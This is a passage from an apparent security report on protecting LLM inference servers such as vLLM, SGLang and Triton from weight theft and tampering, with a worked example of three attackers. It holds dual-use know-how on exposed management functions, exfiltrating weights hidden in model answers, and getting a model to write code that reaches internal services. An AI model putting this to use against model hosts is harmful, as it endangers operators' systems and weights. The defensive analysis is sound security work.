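A safer design would check permission inside the load or update function, so that every route to it went through the same check. Alternatively, the server could reject requests to any address the operator hadn't explicitly opened. If the operator forgot to open one, requests to it would fail, and someone would notice and report the problem. When vLLM leaves an address unprotected, requests to it succeed, so nothing appears to be wrong.

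Neither design helps if the server gives away its credentials, as SGLang did when it returned API keys to callers.

### Removing functions

Most operators can do without management functions by fixing the models at launch, which leaves an attacker no load function to call. To change a model, they start a second server with the new weights, test it, move users to it and shut down the first. This takes spare hardware and, for a large model, some waiting.

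Triton's "none" mode works this way, and NVIDIA recommends it unless the operator needs to change models while the server runs. Operators can also switch off HTTP or gRPC if they need only one of them. Those who build Triton themselves can leave out unused protocols and components, so a later mistake in the settings can't turn them back on.

In vLLM, the equivalent is to keep development mode, runtime adapter loading and the gRPC port off. An operator who needs adapters can load approved ones at launch. Red Hat warns that production servers sometimes have runtime loading on because somebody copied the settings from a test system. If the operator sets Red Hat's security software to block and not just report, it can stop a server with runtime loading on from starting. This is more dependable than a written rule.

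A proxy that forwards only named inference addresses can block most of the functions that an operator can't switch off. vLLM's developers call a proxy the most effective approach for their server, and anyone who shares an Ollama server needs one too. The proxy should use a list of allowed addresses because a list of forbidden ones would miss new addresses, just as vLLM's list of protected prefixes does.

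The proxy helps only if nobody can go around it, so the server should accept connections from the proxy alone, and the operator has to close any ports that outsiders don't need. Red Hat gives a sample network rule for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, but claims too broadly that the rule also stops a compromised helper container and a developer's port-forwarding command. Containers in the same pod, the unit that Kubernetes starts together, share a network connection, and port forwarding normally enters through the machine that hosts the pod. An operator has to separately restrict who can use port forwarding.

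A vLLM plugin can also take over a standard address, and vLLM does not yet check for such conflicts. If that address is approved, the proxy would keep forwarding requests to it without detecting that different code now handles them.

Developers who train models with reinforcement learning often can't remove the weight-update functions, but they can keep their training servers on an isolated network and serve customers from separate servers that don't have those functions.

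### Limiting what an intruder can do

#### Addresses the server may contact

An allowlist of web addresses limits where a server can fetch models or media from. Restricting model sources makes it harder for an attacker to substitute their own package. Restricting image and video sources mainly protects against server-side request forgery, which can expose the machine's cloud credentials.

Arghire (2026) reports in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that attackers exploited CVE-2026-64849 to make MLflow send requests to internal addresses and reveal secrets.

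vLLM lets users supply media from any domain unless the operator sets a list. OpenVINO's server has the safer default of blocking all media addresses until the operator approves some, although it requires no API key unless the operator sets one. Allowlists can also fail when an approved site redirects the server elsewhere, so vLLM suggests turning redirects off. A firewall that blocks the server from internal addresses gives a second layer of protection if the list fails.

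#### Files, accounts and credentials

Read-only storage prevents an intruder on the server from permanently replacing a model, but not from copying it. Other directories need protection too. NVIDIA warns that anyone who can add files to Triton's backend, repository-agent or cache directories may be able to run code. An intruder could also leave code in vLLM's cache that runs again after a restart. Deleting the cache at each restart removes that code.

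An intruder who takes over an inference server can do less damage if the server runs with few permissions. NVIDIA's containers include a restricted account, `triton-server`, but the operator has to select it. The account must still be able to read the model, so it does not prevent theft of the weights being served. It helps protect other files on the machine and makes it harder for the intruder to change the server's own program.

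The serving process also doesn't need permanent access to the company's model storage. A separate program can download the approved weights before the server starts and then exit, leaving no storage credentials on the server. An intruder there could then reach the model being served but nothing else in the storage account.

#### Outgoing traffic

Limits on outgoing traffic slow the copying of weights but do little to prevent their replacement. Blocking all new outgoing connections protects better than limiting their speed, but the server must still send answers to users, and an intruder who controls it could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. The limits therefore have to cover the amount of data in answers as well as connections to unfamiliar addresses.

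#### Signed models

A digital signature lets the operator check that an approved person or program released a set of weights. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and the loading program checks it with a public key. An attacker who can write to storage can alter a file and calculate its new hash, but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. Signatures also avoid the mistake in Amazon's SageMaker library, which stored its secret key where attackers could read it.

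Red Hat recommends signing adapters, recording who trained them and on what data, and identifying each one by its hash rather than by a label such as "latest", which can later refer to a different file. Signing is far less routine for weights than for software, though Red Hat's remark that nobody signs safetensors files is surely an exaggeration.

Like hashes, signatures miss changes made in memory and backdoors that were already in the model.

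### Encrypted storage and confidential computing

Encrypted storage protects the weights from someone who steals a disk or copies a backup without the key, but not from an attacker who sends requests to a running server.

Confidential computing, which runs the server in a hardware enclave, closes part of that gap. The operator can have a key service release the decryption key only after the hardware proves the enclave is running an approved program. A cloud administrator then can't copy the weights by starting a modified server.

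The enclave does not block the approved program's own export functions. A stranger could still misuse SGLang's function for sending weights to new servers, unless the sending server first verified that the receiver was also running approved code in an enclave.

Confidential computing protects well against the machine's owner but poorly against a bug in the inference server. The hardware's proof of what code is running usually describes the code present at startup, so it may remain valid after an attacker exploits a flaw and injects new code.

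### One hardened server, three attackers

Suppose a company serves a private model with 70 billion weights through vLLM and receives 20,000 requests a day. It sets the model at launch and keeps development mode, runtime adapter loading and gRPC off. A gateway on another machine checks users' keys and forwards only chat requests. The firewall lets the server communicate only with that gateway.

A separate program checks the model's signature, puts the files on a read-only disk and exits. The server runs under a restricted account with no cloud credentials and restarts every night with an empty cache.

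The first attacker controls another computer on the company's network but has no API key. The firewall blocks a direct connection to vLLM and the gateway rejects the attacker's requests, so the attacker can't copy or change the weights through the server. The attacker would have to find a flaw in the gateway, as attackers did in GPUStack, or steal an administrator's credentials, which could give direct access to the storage.

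The second attacker is a customer with a valid key, who can chat but can't reach any management function. This customer can still reach flaws in the code that handles requests, such as the vLLM flaws in prompt embeddings and video processing. Turning off image, video and embedding inputs takes some of that code out of reach, and installing updates quickly helps protect the rest.

This customer may also gain network access if the company turns on vLLM's demonstration tools. One of them runs the model's Python code in a container that has no network isolation by default. A customer who persuades the model to write suitable code could reach internal services from the container. The company should leave this tool off or put it on a network with no route to the inference server.

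The third attacker has found such a flaw and can run code in the serving process. Neither a password nor an enclave stops this attacker from reading the weights. The firewall blocks every way of sending them out except in the answers to users.

If an average answer is 2 kilobytes, the server normally sends about 40 MB a day. Suppose the gateway caps outgoing traffic at ten times that, or 400 MB a day. Copying 140 GB of weights would then take 350 days, or about 88 days if they were compressed to half a byte each, and traffic would exceed its normal level the whole time. But a private 35 MB adapter could be copied out in about two hours, so the company would need a much stricter limit if the adapter were the valuable part.

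The attacker can also alter the weights in memory or change the server's answers. Because the disk is read-only and the server restarts every night, each change lasts about a day at most, but the attacker can break in again the next morning if the company hasn't fixed the flaw. The protections also slow theft, but they don't assure users that the answers they get on a given day come from the original model.

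### How far this applies to leading AI developers

Leading developers serve closed models from private systems that outsiders can't inspect. The scans that found thousands of open Ollama servers therefore reveal little about those systems. A stranger who finds an open management port is a less realistic threat to them than a customer with an API key, an employee, or an intruder who already controls another machine in the data centre.

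Some of the public flaws are still relevant. Any service that accepts videos needs software to decode them, and any developer that uses reinforcement learning needs a way to get new weights to the servers that generate answers. Developers may write their own software for these tasks. That would avoid the published bugs in vLLM or SGLang, but fewer outside researchers would have examined the code.

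RAND's main study of the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hardening the interfaces to the model against theft. It also recommends confidential computing and tests by outside teams that imitate real attackers. The study defines five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

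RAND's advice on interfaces applies most directly to inference servers. Reducing the number of authorised people achieves little if hundreds of automated programs can request a copy of the weights or an update to them. A developer following the advice would also need to count those programs and give each one only the functions it uses.

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025, Anthropic said it required two people to authorise access to weights and limited outgoing traffic from the systems that held them. The protections were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. As in the example of the hardened server, the traffic limits depend on the weights being large.

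That approach is harder for a very large service. A developer that sends a billion 2-kilobyte answers each day sends out 2,000 GB, twice the size of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight. A theft could go unnoticed in that total, so the limits need to apply to each server or small group of servers.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for hardware that would keep weights encrypted until they reached an approved GPU. This would leave fewer places where a thief could find a usable copy. The proposal doesn't show how much of OpenAI's own system works this way.

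At least one leak of an unreleased model came from a person with legitimate access. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. A firewall around Mistral's own servers would not have prevented the leak, because Mistral had given the customer a copy.

Outsiders can't tell which management functions leading developers leave on, how many employees and programs can call them, or whether the traffic limits would stop a determined thief. They also can't tell how many theft attempts have failed or gone unnoticed. A developer could let an independent team try to copy a harmless file the size of a model from its serving system and publish the result without revealing how the system works.
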